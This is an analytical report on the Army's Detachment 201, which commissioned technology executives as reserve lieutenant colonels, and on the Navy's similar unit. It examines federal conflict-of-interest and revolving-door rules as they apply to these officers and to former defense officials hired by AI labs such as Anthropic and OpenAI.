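The Army explains the executives' rank of lieutenant colonel by merit. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that they had the education, talent and expertise to enter above lieutenant, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). This justifies a high rank but doesn't explain why seven people with quite different careers all received the same one. The reason may be more practical. Military.com reported in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) that a lieutenant colonel is fairly junior inside the Pentagon, but that this is often the lowest rank that gets an officer into meetings. The Army can also appoint a lieutenant colonel without Senate confirmation.

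The members serve as cyber officers under eight-year contracts. In June 2025 another Army spokesman, Steve Warren, said that they would be in uniform one weekend a month and two full weeks a year (about 38 days), like any other reservist. A year later the Army gave a much lower minimum of 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that the newer members joined as "Individual Mobilization Augmentees." The Army assigns such reservists individually to active-duty organizations, instead of to a reserve unit that trains together. Baker (2026) reports in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* that they can also work remotely. They can serve longer than the minimum, but the Army has not published how many hours anyone has served.

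The Army's account of their training kept changing in the first weeks. Before the ceremony, officials indicated that the four would attend the six-week course for direct-commission officers and take the Army's fitness test. Three days after the ceremony, Task & Purpose issued a correction saying they would do neither. Later that month, the Army described a two-week course, partly online and partly at Fort Benning in Georgia, with marksmanship training. It had also restored the fitness test, but only as a diagnostic that would not affect whether anyone stayed in the program.

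The second group's terms look stricter. Its members may also train partly online, but they must pass annual fitness tests, qualify with weapons, and receive medical training and instruction in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense.

The pay is unlikely to have motivated anyone to join. Military.com estimated it at roughly $10,000 a year, depending on how much time a member gives. Sankar, who sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024, promised to donate his pay to Army Emergency Relief, a charity for soldiers and their families.

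The Army can order reservists to active duty, and Miller called these officers "deployable assets" who were willing to be shot at. But The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* reported the Journal's expectation that they would not get combat roles, and the Army's account of their first year mentions no deployment. For someone who can serve 14 days a year from home, the danger of being sent to war seems remote unless a major war breaks out.

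### The seven officers

Sankar was Palantir's thirteenth employee. The company has worked with the Army longer than any other represented in the unit. It supplies the Army's Vantage data platform, which has 100,000 users, and a targeting and sensor system called Titan. When Sankar was sworn in, Palantir also held a $759 million Army contract for AI development. It does not train frontier models but resells access to them, including Anthropic's under a 2024 agreement.

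Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, joined the company in 2006 and helped build Facebook's News Feed. He is one of four senior executives who report directly to Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote on X that he had accepted the commission "in a personal capacity." Shortly before the ceremony, however, Meta and Anduril had announced that they would seek military work together. The products they hoped to sell included a headset for the Army.

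Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer and had earlier worked for Twitter, Instagram and the satellite company Planet Labs. A caption in the U.S. Army Reserve's *Army Reserve Images* lists satellites and mapping technology among his areas of expertise. He took the oath three days before the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award. His commission can't have produced the award, because agencies take longer than three days to arrange one of that kind.

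McGrew was OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024. By the time of the ceremony, he was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up that employed many former OpenAI developers.

A year later, on 10 June 2026, Driscoll swore in three more. Dane Knecht is chief technology officer of Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors. Sam Pullara is chief technology officer and a managing director at Sutter Hill Ventures, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto. Serkan Piantino co-founded Facebook's AI research group and was later a vice president at Reddit.

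None of the three officers in the second cohort was a serving executive of a frontier lab. Piantino comes closest, but he had left Facebook. Weil had also left OpenAI by then, and the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) calls him the company's former chief product officer. Bosworth was then the only one of the seven officers with an executive post at a lab, and neither Google nor Anthropic has ever had an executive in the unit. Detachment 201 is therefore a smaller part of the labs' ties to the military than its publicity suggests. It connects the Army to the wider technology industry, and above all to Palantir, whose executive shaped the first cohort.

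The Army's description of who may join has narrowed. In June 2025 Visser said the program was open to anyone with the right skills, not only senior people in industry. The Army set up a website for applicants and had nearly 150 résumés by the end of the month. By 2026 it was asking for experience at the level of a company's top executives, at least ten years of work, and a record of growing organizations. After a year of recruiting, the Army had added three officers. It has not said whether they came through the website or through personal connections.

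### What the first four have done

When the Army commissioned the first group, it had no projects for them. Warren told Defense One that they would first learn the basics of being an officer, including "which hand to salute with," and start on specific work later. Butler expected them to advise on broad matters such as recruiting and training people with technical skills. The Journal expected them to teach soldiers to use AI systems, improve fitness with health data, and advise on buying more commercial technology, which would be the task closest to their employers' business.

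After a year, the Army said the four's "strategic counsel" had influenced the analysis of data on munitions supply chains, investments in the "organic industrial base" (the Army's own arsenals, depots and ammunition plants), and basic strategies for autonomous systems and for defense against drones.

In a January 2026 interview, according to DefenseScoop, Miller said that the executives had spent time with units, in uniform, and had helped the Army work out how to place software developers in fighting units such as the 4th Infantry Division. He said they had also identified critical supply chains, with the aim of making munitions faster, and had worked on adapting the methods of self-driving cars to robots in the air and at sea. Miller said that Sankar could not work on AI programs as a reservist and had been most helpful with managing the Army's talent.

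These are sensible subjects for technology executives. Munitions supply had become a serious worry by 2026 because the war in Iran had strained American stockpiles. Software companies often send engineers to work beside their customers, so executives from Palantir or OpenAI could have useful advice on placing developers with troops.

But outsiders can check almost none of it. The Army has not published a report, a recommendation or a decision that changed because of the four, and its announcement does not specify which of them worked on what. When DefenseScoop asked for more detail, a spokesperson repeated the same list. This omission matters most for the counter-drone strategy, because OpenAI had been working on drone defense with Anduril since December 2024 and the public can't tell whether Weil had any part in the strategy.

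The Army said in its release only that the executives' advice "influenced" data analysis for munitions supply, which is also a weak claim. Task & Purpose later reported a stronger claim in 2026, when it cited officials as saying that the executives had helped to build tools for this analysis.

If each of the four served the 112-hour minimum, they gave the Army a total of 448 hours in a year, including training. That is about eleven weeks of one person's full-time work, spread over at least five subjects. They may well have served longer, and good advice can take ten minutes to give, but they probably commented on these projects rather than carried them out. Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, an Army spokesman, similarly described the work to Baker as advisory and brainstorming sessions with senior leaders, though he added that members also advise teams directly on technical changes.

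### Why uniforms?

The Star's *Silicon Valley's military turn* (2025) quotes Driscoll as saying of the first four executives, "We desperately need what they are good at." Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides and found strong support for bringing in technical talent, but nearly all of them criticized how the Army had introduced the unit, mostly over conflicts of interest. The Army could have sought the executives' advice through a civilian board instead of commissioning them.

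DefenseScoop put this question to Miller. He first answered that the executives wanted to serve in uniform, which explains why they accepted commissions but not why the Army offered them. His second, better answer was that soldiers respond differently to someone who wears the uniform and comes to a unit to solve its problems. That may well be true of the time the executives spent with units, but it applies much less to strategy papers, industrial investment and brainstorming with generals, which make up most of the work the Army has described. A general can listen to a civilian, and 14 days a year is very little time to win soldiers' trust.

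On its recruiting website, the Army argued that a commission gives advisers "skin in the game." The argument has some merit, since a reservist signs up for eight years and a consultant can leave at any time. However, the members have kept their jobs and given up little of their time, and the pay is trivial to people as wealthy as they are. They are mainly risking their reputations, as members of a civilian board also do.

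Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, gave a stronger argument. She told Military.com that in a war in the Indo-Pacific the United States would need to call on more people like these executives, including logistics experts from UPS or FedEx as well as technologists. The Army can order reservists to active duty, but not consultants or members of an advisory board. Even so, chief technology officers are an odd choice for this purpose, because in a major war the Army would probably want Palantir's to stay at the company and keep its software running. The argument is much stronger for engineers and logistics managers a few levels below them.

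The Army has started recruiting such people. In November 2025 it put all direct commissions under its recruiting command to cut the wait from 18 months to about six. It plans for most of the new officers to be lieutenants and captains with three to five years' experience in technology. Unlike the executives, they attend the normal course for direct-commission officers and then the full training for their specialty before they join a unit. A selection board in May and June 2026 considered 60 candidates, more than the Army used to commission this way in a year, but Lincoln does not say how many it accepted.

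Johnson told Task & Purpose that the Army had learned from the Detachment 201 pilot how many good candidates the long wait was putting off. This may be the unit's most useful result so far. It also fits the Army's original description of the swearing-in as the start of a bigger effort to inspire technology professionals to serve without leaving their careers. The publicity probably attracted applicants, but the Army could have learned that an 18-month wait was too long by asking the people who had given up.

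### The Navy Innovation Unit

The Navy adopted the idea in June 2026, with several changes. Its new Navy Innovation Unit, part of the Navy Reserve, also offers direct commissions to people who keep their private-sector jobs, according to *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts* (Jamison, 2026). But the Navy advertised the places before it filled them. It sought early employees of start-ups and people who had built successful products, and promised to consider their patents, published research and contributions to open-source software.

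The Navy's new innovation unit had received about 300 applications for 10 places by 5 November 2026, according to Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy who oversees personnel and the reserves (Harper, 2026, *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*). Kohlmann told a conference that he wanted founders and chief executives who were "AI natives" for those places. The Navy was matching them with 15 existing reservists who had civilian jobs at leading Silicon Valley organizations. Most of the unit will therefore already know the Navy, whereas Detachment 201 began with four members who had never served.

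The outsiders enter as lieutenant commanders or commanders, the naval equivalents of major and lieutenant colonel. Commander and lieutenant colonel are the highest reserve ranks that don't require the Senate's consent. Kohlmann said the Navy would tell them to "go run wild within our systems and help us get better." He did not name the companies that employ the 15 reservists, so it isn't clear whether any work for a frontier lab.

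## Conflict-of-interest rules for the executives in uniform

Several members of Detachment 201 advise the Army on technology while holding senior jobs at companies that sell technology to it. A 1962 federal law makes it a crime for officials, including reserve officers on duty, to work on government business in which they or their employers have money at stake. The law is strict about contracts, looser about advice on what the Army should want to buy, and barely covers what executives learn while in uniform.

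### What section 208 forbids

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's title on *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* bars an official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a contract or other particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a distinct group of them, rather than on broad policy. The interests of the official's spouse, minor children and general partners count as his own. So do those of any organization that he serves as an officer, director or employee, or with which he is negotiating for a job.

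For Detachment 201, the employer's interests matter most. An official may usually disregard stock worth up to $15,000, according to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024), and can end a conflict that comes only from shares by selling them. Selling shares doesn't remove a conflict that comes from an executive's job. As long as Shyam Sankar works for Palantir, the company's financial interest in an Army contract counts as his, even if he owns no shares.

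An official can also break the law just by giving advice. Section 208 lists "the rendering of advice" as a way of taking part in a matter, along with decision, approval and recommendation. The Army describes the executives as advisers, but that doesn't exempt them.

The official who appointed someone may grant a waiver in advance if the person's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office describes waivers as rare, and an interest like Sankar's is very unlikely to qualify. Members of federal advisory committees can get a looser waiver if the appointing official certifies that the government's need for them outweighs the possible conflict, but serving as a reserve officer does not make someone eligible for it. In this respect the executives face stricter rules in the Army Reserve than they would on a civilian advisory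 committee, which is a point in favor of commissioning them.

### When a reserve officer counts as an official

Section 208 covers both regular officials and special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days in any 365 and face lighter rules in some other respects. Another section of the U.S. Code classifies a reserve officer as a special government employee "while on active duty solely for training." A reserve officer who volunteers for more than 130 days of active duty counts as a regular official, as a federal appeals court confirmed in a case summarized in the Office of Government Ethics' *U.S. v. Baird* (1994). If the Army calls up a reserve officer involuntarily, the officer remains a special government employee regardless of how long the service lasts.

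The definition leaves a small gap because it does not mention inactive duty, which is how military law classes the weekend drills that make up much of a reservist's service. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, a reservist who is not on active duty is not a federal employee merely because of his appointment, oath or status. A lawyer could argue that section 208 does not cover an executive who advises a general on a drill day.

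The Pentagon's Joint Ethics Regulation makes this argument less useful, because it applies to reservists whenever they perform official duties or use their military title or position off duty. In the examples given by the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Clarification of Application of JER to Members of the National Guard* (2014), a nonbinding advisory on an older version of the regulation, the rules cover a reserve commander who asks for donations on official stationery, even on a day off, but not a National Guard member who merely wears his uniform to collect an award and receives a valuable gift there. So for most of the year these rules treat Andrew Bosworth only as an executive of Meta.

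The executives also fall under the lighter rules for special government employees. A regular officer may not represent a company before the government, but a special government employee may, unless the matter is a contract or dispute he worked on as an official. Once he has served more than 60 days in the Pentagon within a year, the ban widens to every contract or dispute pending there. The executives' minimum is about 14 days a year, and the heavier schedule the Army first described came to only 38. Sankar may therefore meet a general while in uniform one week and sell him Palantir's software the next, provided he has not worked on that purchase for the Army. Palantir may also pay his salary for the days he serves, because the ban on outside pay for government work exempts special government employees.

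Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, the Army spokesman, told DefenseScoop that members must also submit a confidential financial disclosure, OGE Form 450, and take ethics training every year, and that lawyers review each task the Army gives them. Ethics officials use the form to look for conflicts, but the public can't see it.

The legal review protects the executive as well as the Army. An official who relies in good faith on an ethics official's advice will usually escape discipline, according to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office, and prosecutors are less likely to charge him. If a lawyer wrongly clears a task, probably nobody will be penalized. Prosecutions are also rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal enforcement statistics, lists two under section 208 across all agencies in fiscal year 2026.

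### One executive, three requests for advice

Suppose a lieutenant colonel in the detachment is also chief technology officer of a company that makes drone-detection software and owns $1 million of its stock. During a week of duty, a general asks him which vendor the Army should choose for a drone-detection contract, what such software should be able to do, and how the Army could recruit more programmers.

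The law bars an executive in uniform from advising on the choice of vendor if his company is competing. Section 208 covers contracts, and the award plainly affects his employer. The amount at stake does not matter under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). The ban also applies well before anyone compares bids. In an example from the DoD Standards of Conduct Office, someone who works for a weapon's manufacturer may not even join a discussion of whether to continue the program. Howard told DefenseScoop that the detachment's officers are "legally barred from the vendor selection process." If he meant every selection, including those in which a member's company has no interest, the Army's rule is stricter than section 208.

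Advice on what the software should do is harder to classify, because there may be no contract or bidders yet. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, policymaking can be a particular matter if it focuses narrowly on a distinct group. A rule for meatpacking companies alone qualifies, but a safety rule for all employers does not. The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the law, also treats safety standards for the trucking industry as a particular matter, even if the motive is to protect the public. In the regulation's military example, the US response to the invasion of an ally is not a particular matter, but a decision on whether to close a specific oil pipeline near the fighting is. The regulation's examples come from an old edition, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) still defined the main terms in the same words.

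By analogy, the executive may tell the general that the Army neglects the threat from drones. But if he recommends features that only a few companies, including his own, can supply, he is probably advising on a particular matter.

The executive could still argue that the law doesn't apply to his work on a requirement. It applies only if the matter will have a direct and predictable effect on his finances or his company's, and years may pass between a requirement and a sale. Before any sale, the Army has to find the money and hold a competition, and his company has to win it. Under the regulation, an effect is not direct if it depends on speculative events or on events unrelated to the matter. But an effect can be direct without being immediate, and it is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will occur. His argument is weaker the more closely the requirement matches a product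 his company already makes.

The first four members' advice on the Army's counter-drone strategy falls in this uncertain area. Such a strategy may be a general statement of priorities or may be detailed enough to favor certain products. The Army has not disclosed how its lawyers classified the work.

The executive may freely answer the question about recruiting, because how the Army attracts programmers is broad personnel policy in which his company has no direct stake. He would lose that freedom if the Army considered buying recruiting software from his company, since the regulation treats even a contract to train an agency's staff as a particular matter. Sankar's reserve work fits this distinction, since it includes talent management but excludes AI programs.

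### What recusal does not cover

Even an officer who advises only on recruiting spends his duty days with soldiers and generals. He may learn which systems are failing, what the Army expects to need in five years, and who will be in charge of buying it. Section 208 restricts the matters he works on but does not cover what he learns this way.

Special government employees also may not disclose nonpublic information without permission, or use it in a financial transaction to benefit themselves or anyone else. The Blaze, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that members of the detachment may not share any information with their civilian employers. These rules could help catch someone who forwards a document or trades stock on nonpublic information, but they are much less useful against a chief technology officer who remembers a general's complaints when deciding what his company should develop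 next.

A member may not use his military title to promote his company, but no rule stops him from getting to know officers who will recognize his name when he later calls. Military.com expected service in the detachment to bring more networking inside the Pentagon and constant direct contact with Army leaders, though it noted that being a company executive probably gives someone more influence than being a reserve officer without a notable title. These contacts are therefore likely to be a small advantage for Palantir, which the Army's leaders already know well, and a larger one for a company that has done little business with them.

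Army Technology, a trade publication, argued that the arrangement gives companies privileged insight into future military needs and lets them shape purchases from which they profit. Its claim that no formal mechanism exists to vet or limit the executives goes too far, since section 208 and the disclosure form are such mechanisms. Its point about privileged insight is stronger, and the Army would find it hard to remove this advantage because advisers need to see a unit's problems to give much useful advice about them.

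### Did the executives refuse to recuse themselves?

In June 2025, *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* reported that the first four members would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Department of Defense. In June 2026, Howard told DefenseScoop that the Joint Ethics Regulation required recusal from "any matter affecting the financial interests of members."

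The two seemingly contradictory statements can both be true, because they may concern different conduct. Section 208 applies only to what an executive does as an official, not to his dealings with the Pentagon on behalf of his company. If the 2025 report meant that Sankar and the others would go on selling to the Pentagon in their civilian jobs, it was right, and the law still lets them do so within the limits on representation. But it was wrong if it meant that they could advise the Army on their own companies' contracts, because the law did not leave recusal up to them or to the Army.

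The article does not make clear which was meant. It quotes no official saying that members could handle their own companies' business in uniform, and it reports that the Army insisted they would have no part in decisions on government contracts. The Next Web later wrote, more carefully, that members would not have to recuse themselves from "all" of the department's business dealings.

The Army's answer to questions about oversight improved over the year. When reporters asked in 2025 what oversight there would be, Steve Warren, then a spokesman, replied that the executives were not making acquisition decisions and were not senior decision-makers. That did not resolve the concern, because advice can break the law too. Military.com found virtually no systematic oversight of possible conflicts at that time. By 2026 the Army could list a disclosure form, training and legal reviews. It is unclear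 whether these were all in place from the start or whether the Army added some after the criticism.

### The contracts that critics cite

Palantir is the clearest case. It already held an Army contract for AI development when Sankar joined, and The Next Web also cited an $823 million Army contract for intelligence analytics and the Pentagon's recent choice of Palantir as its primary AI platform. The Next Web valued Sankar's stock and options at more than $200 million. A 1 percent rise in Palantir's share price would be worth roughly $2 million to him, about 200 times what a part-time officer of his rank earns in a year. Neither The Next Web nor Military.com alleges that he took part in any of these awards as an officer.

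Critics also mention that Sankar sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024. He sold it the year before he took his oath, so he can't have been trading on anything he learned as an officer, and the sales reduced his stake in the company. The sales show how much money he can make when Palantir does well, but they are not evidence of misconduct.

Bosworth's case depends on Meta's partnership with Anduril. Section 208 bars him from advising the Army on the headset that the two companies hoped to sell it. The law applies less clearly to Anduril's other products, because it counts the interests of an official's employer as his own but not those of the employer's commercial partners. If Anduril offered the Army a drone from which Meta would earn nothing, section 208 might not stop Bosworth from giving an opinion. Under a separate rule on impartiality, if the partnership would raise doubts about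 his fairness, he should consult a supervisor or ethics official first. The Army's lawyers would presumably tell him to stay out.

Weil had a similar conflict over OpenAI's Pentagon award. He has since left the company, but a 2022 defense law still restricts him. According to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office, for two years after leaving an employer, Pentagon personnel may not work on a contract or similar matter to which that employer is a party. Weil therefore can't advise the Army on an OpenAI contract until at least the middle of 2027. For Bob McGrew, who left OpenAI in November 2024, the two years ended in November 2026. If either man still owns a substantial amount of OpenAI stock, section 208 also bars him from such work, however long ago he left.

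### The complaint to the inspector general

On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, asked Steven Stebbins, who headed the Pentagon inspector general's office, to investigate the four appointments. In its letter, quoted by MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the group argued that the executives had a clear financial interest in the Pentagon's adoption of AI and might use their positions or nonpublic information to help their employers. It compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox." It said that the companies had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and that the Pentagon had already awarded Palantir and its subsidiaries more than $1 billion in contracts.

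The letter, as MeriTalk quoted it, warned of a risk and did not accuse any of the four of a specific violation. It described their posts as "overseeing the use and deployment of artificial intelligence," which goes well beyond the advisory work the Army has described. Its point about disclosure was better supported. Palantir and Meta publish their executives' pay, but the group found no such figures for OpenAI or Thinking Machines Lab. The inspector general's office could fill this gap by comparing the confidential forms with the tasks each member carried out.

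The outcome of the complaint is unclear. Almost a year later, The Next Web still described it as a request and mentioned no investigation, finding or refusal. Inspectors general can close a complaint without announcing it, so the lack of news does not mean the office cleared the executives.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, has since begun investigating whether the group broke the limits on lobbying by tax-exempt charities. The committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Violations of Political Lobbying Restrictions* (2026) describes the group as such a charity, though MeriTalk called it a political action committee. The investigation has no bearing on whether the complaint was justified.

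### Unearned rank and favoritism

The Army says the executives' education and expertise merit their rank, which is a fair answer to critics who say they did not earn it through years of service. But rank also bears on conflicts of interest because it can influence lower-ranking officers. A captain or major testing a product may hesitate to criticize it if the manufacturer's chief technology officer outranks him. Even if the executive has recused himself and said nothing about the test, the junior officer may worry about his own career.

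The favoritism objection also concerns people other than the executives. Several officials told Military.com that future deals with the four executives' companies could look like favors, and that competing contractors might resent them. Warren replied that favoring a company would be against the Army's interest because the Army wanted competition. He added that "these guys will help us think about that." In 2026 Howard pointed to the separation between the detachment's officers and vendor selection.

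Warren's answer plausibly describes the Army's interests, but not every official will necessarily act in line with them. His remark that the executives would help the Army think about competition is a little awkward, since changes in how the Army buys technology could benefit their companies. Such general advice is probably legal, because it affects a large and varied group of suppliers. Howard's separation of duties keeps Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, away from the people who choose vendors, but it can't stop them from knowing that the Army's leaders wanted him as an adviser and gave him a uniform.

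Neither the complaint, as MeriTalk quoted it, nor Military.com's reporting identifies a contract that a company won because of its executive's commission. The Army could publish a list of the tasks it gave each member and the tasks its lawyers rejected, which would make the charge easier to judge without releasing anyone's confidential financial disclosures.

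## Officials hired by the labs since August 2025

Four labs had Pentagon agreements by mid-July 2025, so they did not need these later hires to win a first agreement. Some of the newcomers had held higher office than most earlier recruits. One, a former acting secretary of defense, advises Anthropic, and another, a former secretary of the Army, works for OpenAI.

### Anthropic's advisory council

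Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025, six weeks after its Pentagon award. According to the announcement, which Intelligence Community News reprinted, Anthropic wanted the eleven members to help find and develop uses of AI for the United States and its close allies, in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. They would also deepen the company's partnerships with government and support industry standards for national security work.

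Several members had worked at or overseen the agencies that Anthropic sells to. Patrick Shanahan was acting secretary of defense in the first Trump administration, after three decades at Boeing. Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, chaired the subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending. David Cohen was deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber directed cybersecurity at the NSA.

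Anthropic evidently tried to balance the parties. Judging by their careers, five members had worked as or for Republicans, five had worked as or for Democrats, and Luber was a career civil servant. Two had advised opposing leaders in Congress on national security. Two others, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, had run the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, under Trump and Biden respectively. The company had good reason to be careful, because Trump officials had complained that spring about the former Biden officials on its staff.

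Some members had other jobs that could conflict with advising Anthropic. Shanahan ran an aircraft manufacturer, Spirit AeroSystems, and sat on the board of Leidos, a large defense contractor. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken were serving on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that subject because it wanted tighter controls on exports of AI technology to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic disclosed these posts in the members' biographies in its announcement but did not explain there how it would handle conflicts.

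Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as Anthropic's way of securing a place in the well-funded national security sector, which is close to what the company itself said about partnerships and applications. New India Abroad reported that Anthropic planned to enlarge the council as its work with public institutions grew. However, no member has a documented role in a contract, and the council did not prevent Anthropic from losing its Pentagon agreement six months later.

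### Chris Liddell on Anthropic's board

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. He is more a businessman with White House experience than a security official. He was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, then deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term. He also directed a White House council on modernizing the government's technology, according to Anthropic, and has worked on several presidential transitions.

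Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company wanted Liddell's judgment and governance experience. Anthropic probably also wanted a director whom Republicans trusted. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) discussed the appointment alongside the company's public quarrel with David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, who in October 2025 had accused an Anthropic founder of "fearmongering". If Anthropic hoped Liddell would improve relations, he had very little time, because the Pentagon broke with the company later in the month he was appointed.

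Anthropic did not say whether its stockholders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust elected Liddell, but it was probably the Trust. When Vas Narasimhan became the seventh director, Anthropic said that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority, or at least four of the seven. Unless the Trust appointed Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei or the investor Yasmin Razavi, its appointees must be the other four directors, including Liddell. In that case, Richard Fontaine, who sits on both the Trust and the advisory council, probably had a say in choosing him.

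### Dan Driscoll at OpenAI

Dan Driscoll is OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization, a post the company created for him. In its announcement of 2 November 2026, OpenAI said that he would work with its leaders and outside partners, particularly on helping US allies use AI responsibly, and would help its staff understand what national security institutions need. The work builds on Daybreak, a cyber defense program that OpenAI has opened to Ukraine and pitched to American utilities, according to *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026).

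Driscoll had run the Army since February 2025. He was in charge when it commissioned the members of Detachment 201, including Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI. He also pushed for cheap battlefield drones and wanted the military to buy commercial software instead of custom-built programs.

Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, thought the new job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns, Rogelberg reported. Lee said the hire was part of a trend at OpenAI of recruiting significant officials to strengthen its business with government agencies.

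The concern about Driscoll's time in office depends largely on when he and OpenAI began discussing a job, which is not public. If they began negotiating while he was still secretary, section 208, which also covers the executives in uniform, required him to stay out of any Army contract that affected OpenAI. His support for commercial software probably benefited OpenAI, but it also benefited many other companies, and section 208 does not cover policy that broad.

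Driscoll may be of little use in the Pentagon at the moment. He left after months of tension with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, over promotions and the scale of modernization. General Randy George, the Army's top officer, lost his job in April, and General Christopher Donahue, who championed the use of drones in Ukraine, resigned in June. But Driscoll still knows Vice President JD Vance, a law school classmate.

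OpenAI's emphasis on allies suits him better. As secretary he traveled across Europe several times to broker talks between Ukrainian and European officials about ending the war with Russia. Allied governments are also the customers he can approach most freely, because the rules on former officials mainly restrict contact with their own government.

### Whom Nakasone and Driscoll may contact

Two federal laws limit what former Pentagon officials may do on behalf of a new employer, but neither prevents anyone from taking a job. Section 207 of title 18, the federal criminal code, applies to the whole executive branch. Section 1045 of the defense authorization act for 2018 applies only to senior Pentagon officials. The Office of Government Ethics' summary, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, states explicitly that section 207 does not bar anyone from taking a job.

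Section 207 mostly restricts contact with officials, according to its text on govinfo, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. A former official may never contact the government on a company's behalf about a contract, or another matter between specific parties, that he worked on personally and substantially. For two years after leaving government, he also may not do so about such matters that were pending under his responsibility in his last year there, even if he never worked on them. For one year, a former senior official may not ask his old agency for anything on someone else's behalf.

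Section 1045 adds a cooling-off period for lobbying, which lasts two years for three- and four-star generals and admirals and for civilians of equivalent rank. DeLacy (2018), in *New Post-Employment Restrictions for Certain DoD Officials*, counted civilians at level III or above on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the government's top officials. That includes the secretary of the Army, who is at level II. Inside Political Law (2018), a legal blog, noted that this ban extends to the entire Pentagon, while section 207 may cover only the part where the person worked. The section 1045 ban applies to contact with senior officials, such as generals and political appointees, but not with a colonel who runs a program.

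| Restriction | Nakasone (retired February 2024) | Driscoll (left September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking action from the old agency (section 207) | until February 2025 | until September 2027 |
| Contracts and similar matters under his responsibility in his last year (section 207) | until February 2026 | until September 2028 |
| Lobbying senior officials on Pentagon matters (section 1045) | until February 2026 | until September 2028 |
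| Contracts and similar matters he worked on himself (section 207) | for life | for life |

When Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, he could immediately approach the CIA or members of Congress on the company's behalf, except about specific matters from his old job. He had to wait until February 2025 to approach the NSA or Cyber Command, and until February 2026 to lobby senior officials anywhere in the Pentagon.

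Given these dates, he could not legally have lobbied senior Pentagon officials for OpenAI's June 2025 award. He could legally have helped only by advising colleagues at OpenAI or by talking to people too junior for section 1045 to cover. His two-year ban ended in February 2026, the month OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The timing may be a coincidence, and he has no documented role in the deal.

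The U.S. Army lists Adam Telle as acting secretary from 3 September 2026, so Driscoll's restrictions began at about that time. Section 207 treats some parts of the Pentagon as separate agencies, but not for officials on the Executive Schedule, so until September 2027 Driscoll may not ask anyone in the Pentagon for anything on OpenAI's behalf. In the second year he may call a colonel, but not a general, about a new purchase. He may not call either about a contract that was pending in the Army while he ran it. From September 2028 he may call anyone, except about matters he worked on himself.

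The wording of Section 1045 quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Is the Revolving Door Sticking?* suggests that it also covers lobbying senior executive branch officials outside the Pentagon about Defense Department matters. For two years, Driscoll may not ask Vance to help with a Pentagon contract, though he may ask him to support OpenAI's position on state AI laws.

Section 207 places one unusual limit on his work with allies. For a year after leaving office, former senior officials may not help a foreign government influence any US agency's decision, even behind the scenes. He can advise Ukraine now on defending its networks, but until September 2027 he cannot help it persuade the Pentagon to pay for them.

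Otherwise, advice inside the company is mostly legal, because talking to a colleague is not an attempt to influence an official. Driscoll may explain to OpenAI's staff how the Army chooses software, who makes the decision and what commanders complain about, as long as he does not reveal classified or other protected information. A general ban on such advice would make it very hard for former officials to work in their own field, and would probably lead some people to refuse government jobs. But because the advice is allowed, a company can use much of what a former official knows from the first day, and has to wait only for him to contact officials on its behalf.

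Section 1045 restricts some of this help. *2018 NDAA Imposes Sweeping New Revolving Door Restrictions on Lobbying Activities*, a law firm's client alert, interpreted it as covering behind-the-scenes work connected with direct contacts. Under that interpretation, Driscoll may teach Katrina Mulligan's national security team how the Army's budget works, but he may not write her talking points for a meeting with an under secretary of defense. Whether the work is allowed depends on what he intends it for, which hardly anyone outside OpenAI could check.

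### Hiring against spies

Many of the former intelligence officers and investigators at the labs look for spies, thieves and leakers, including among the labs' own employees.

Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Reuters and Ma (2026) reported these figures, which come from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures count people by the work they do rather than by their last employer, so they don't show how many came from intelligence agencies.

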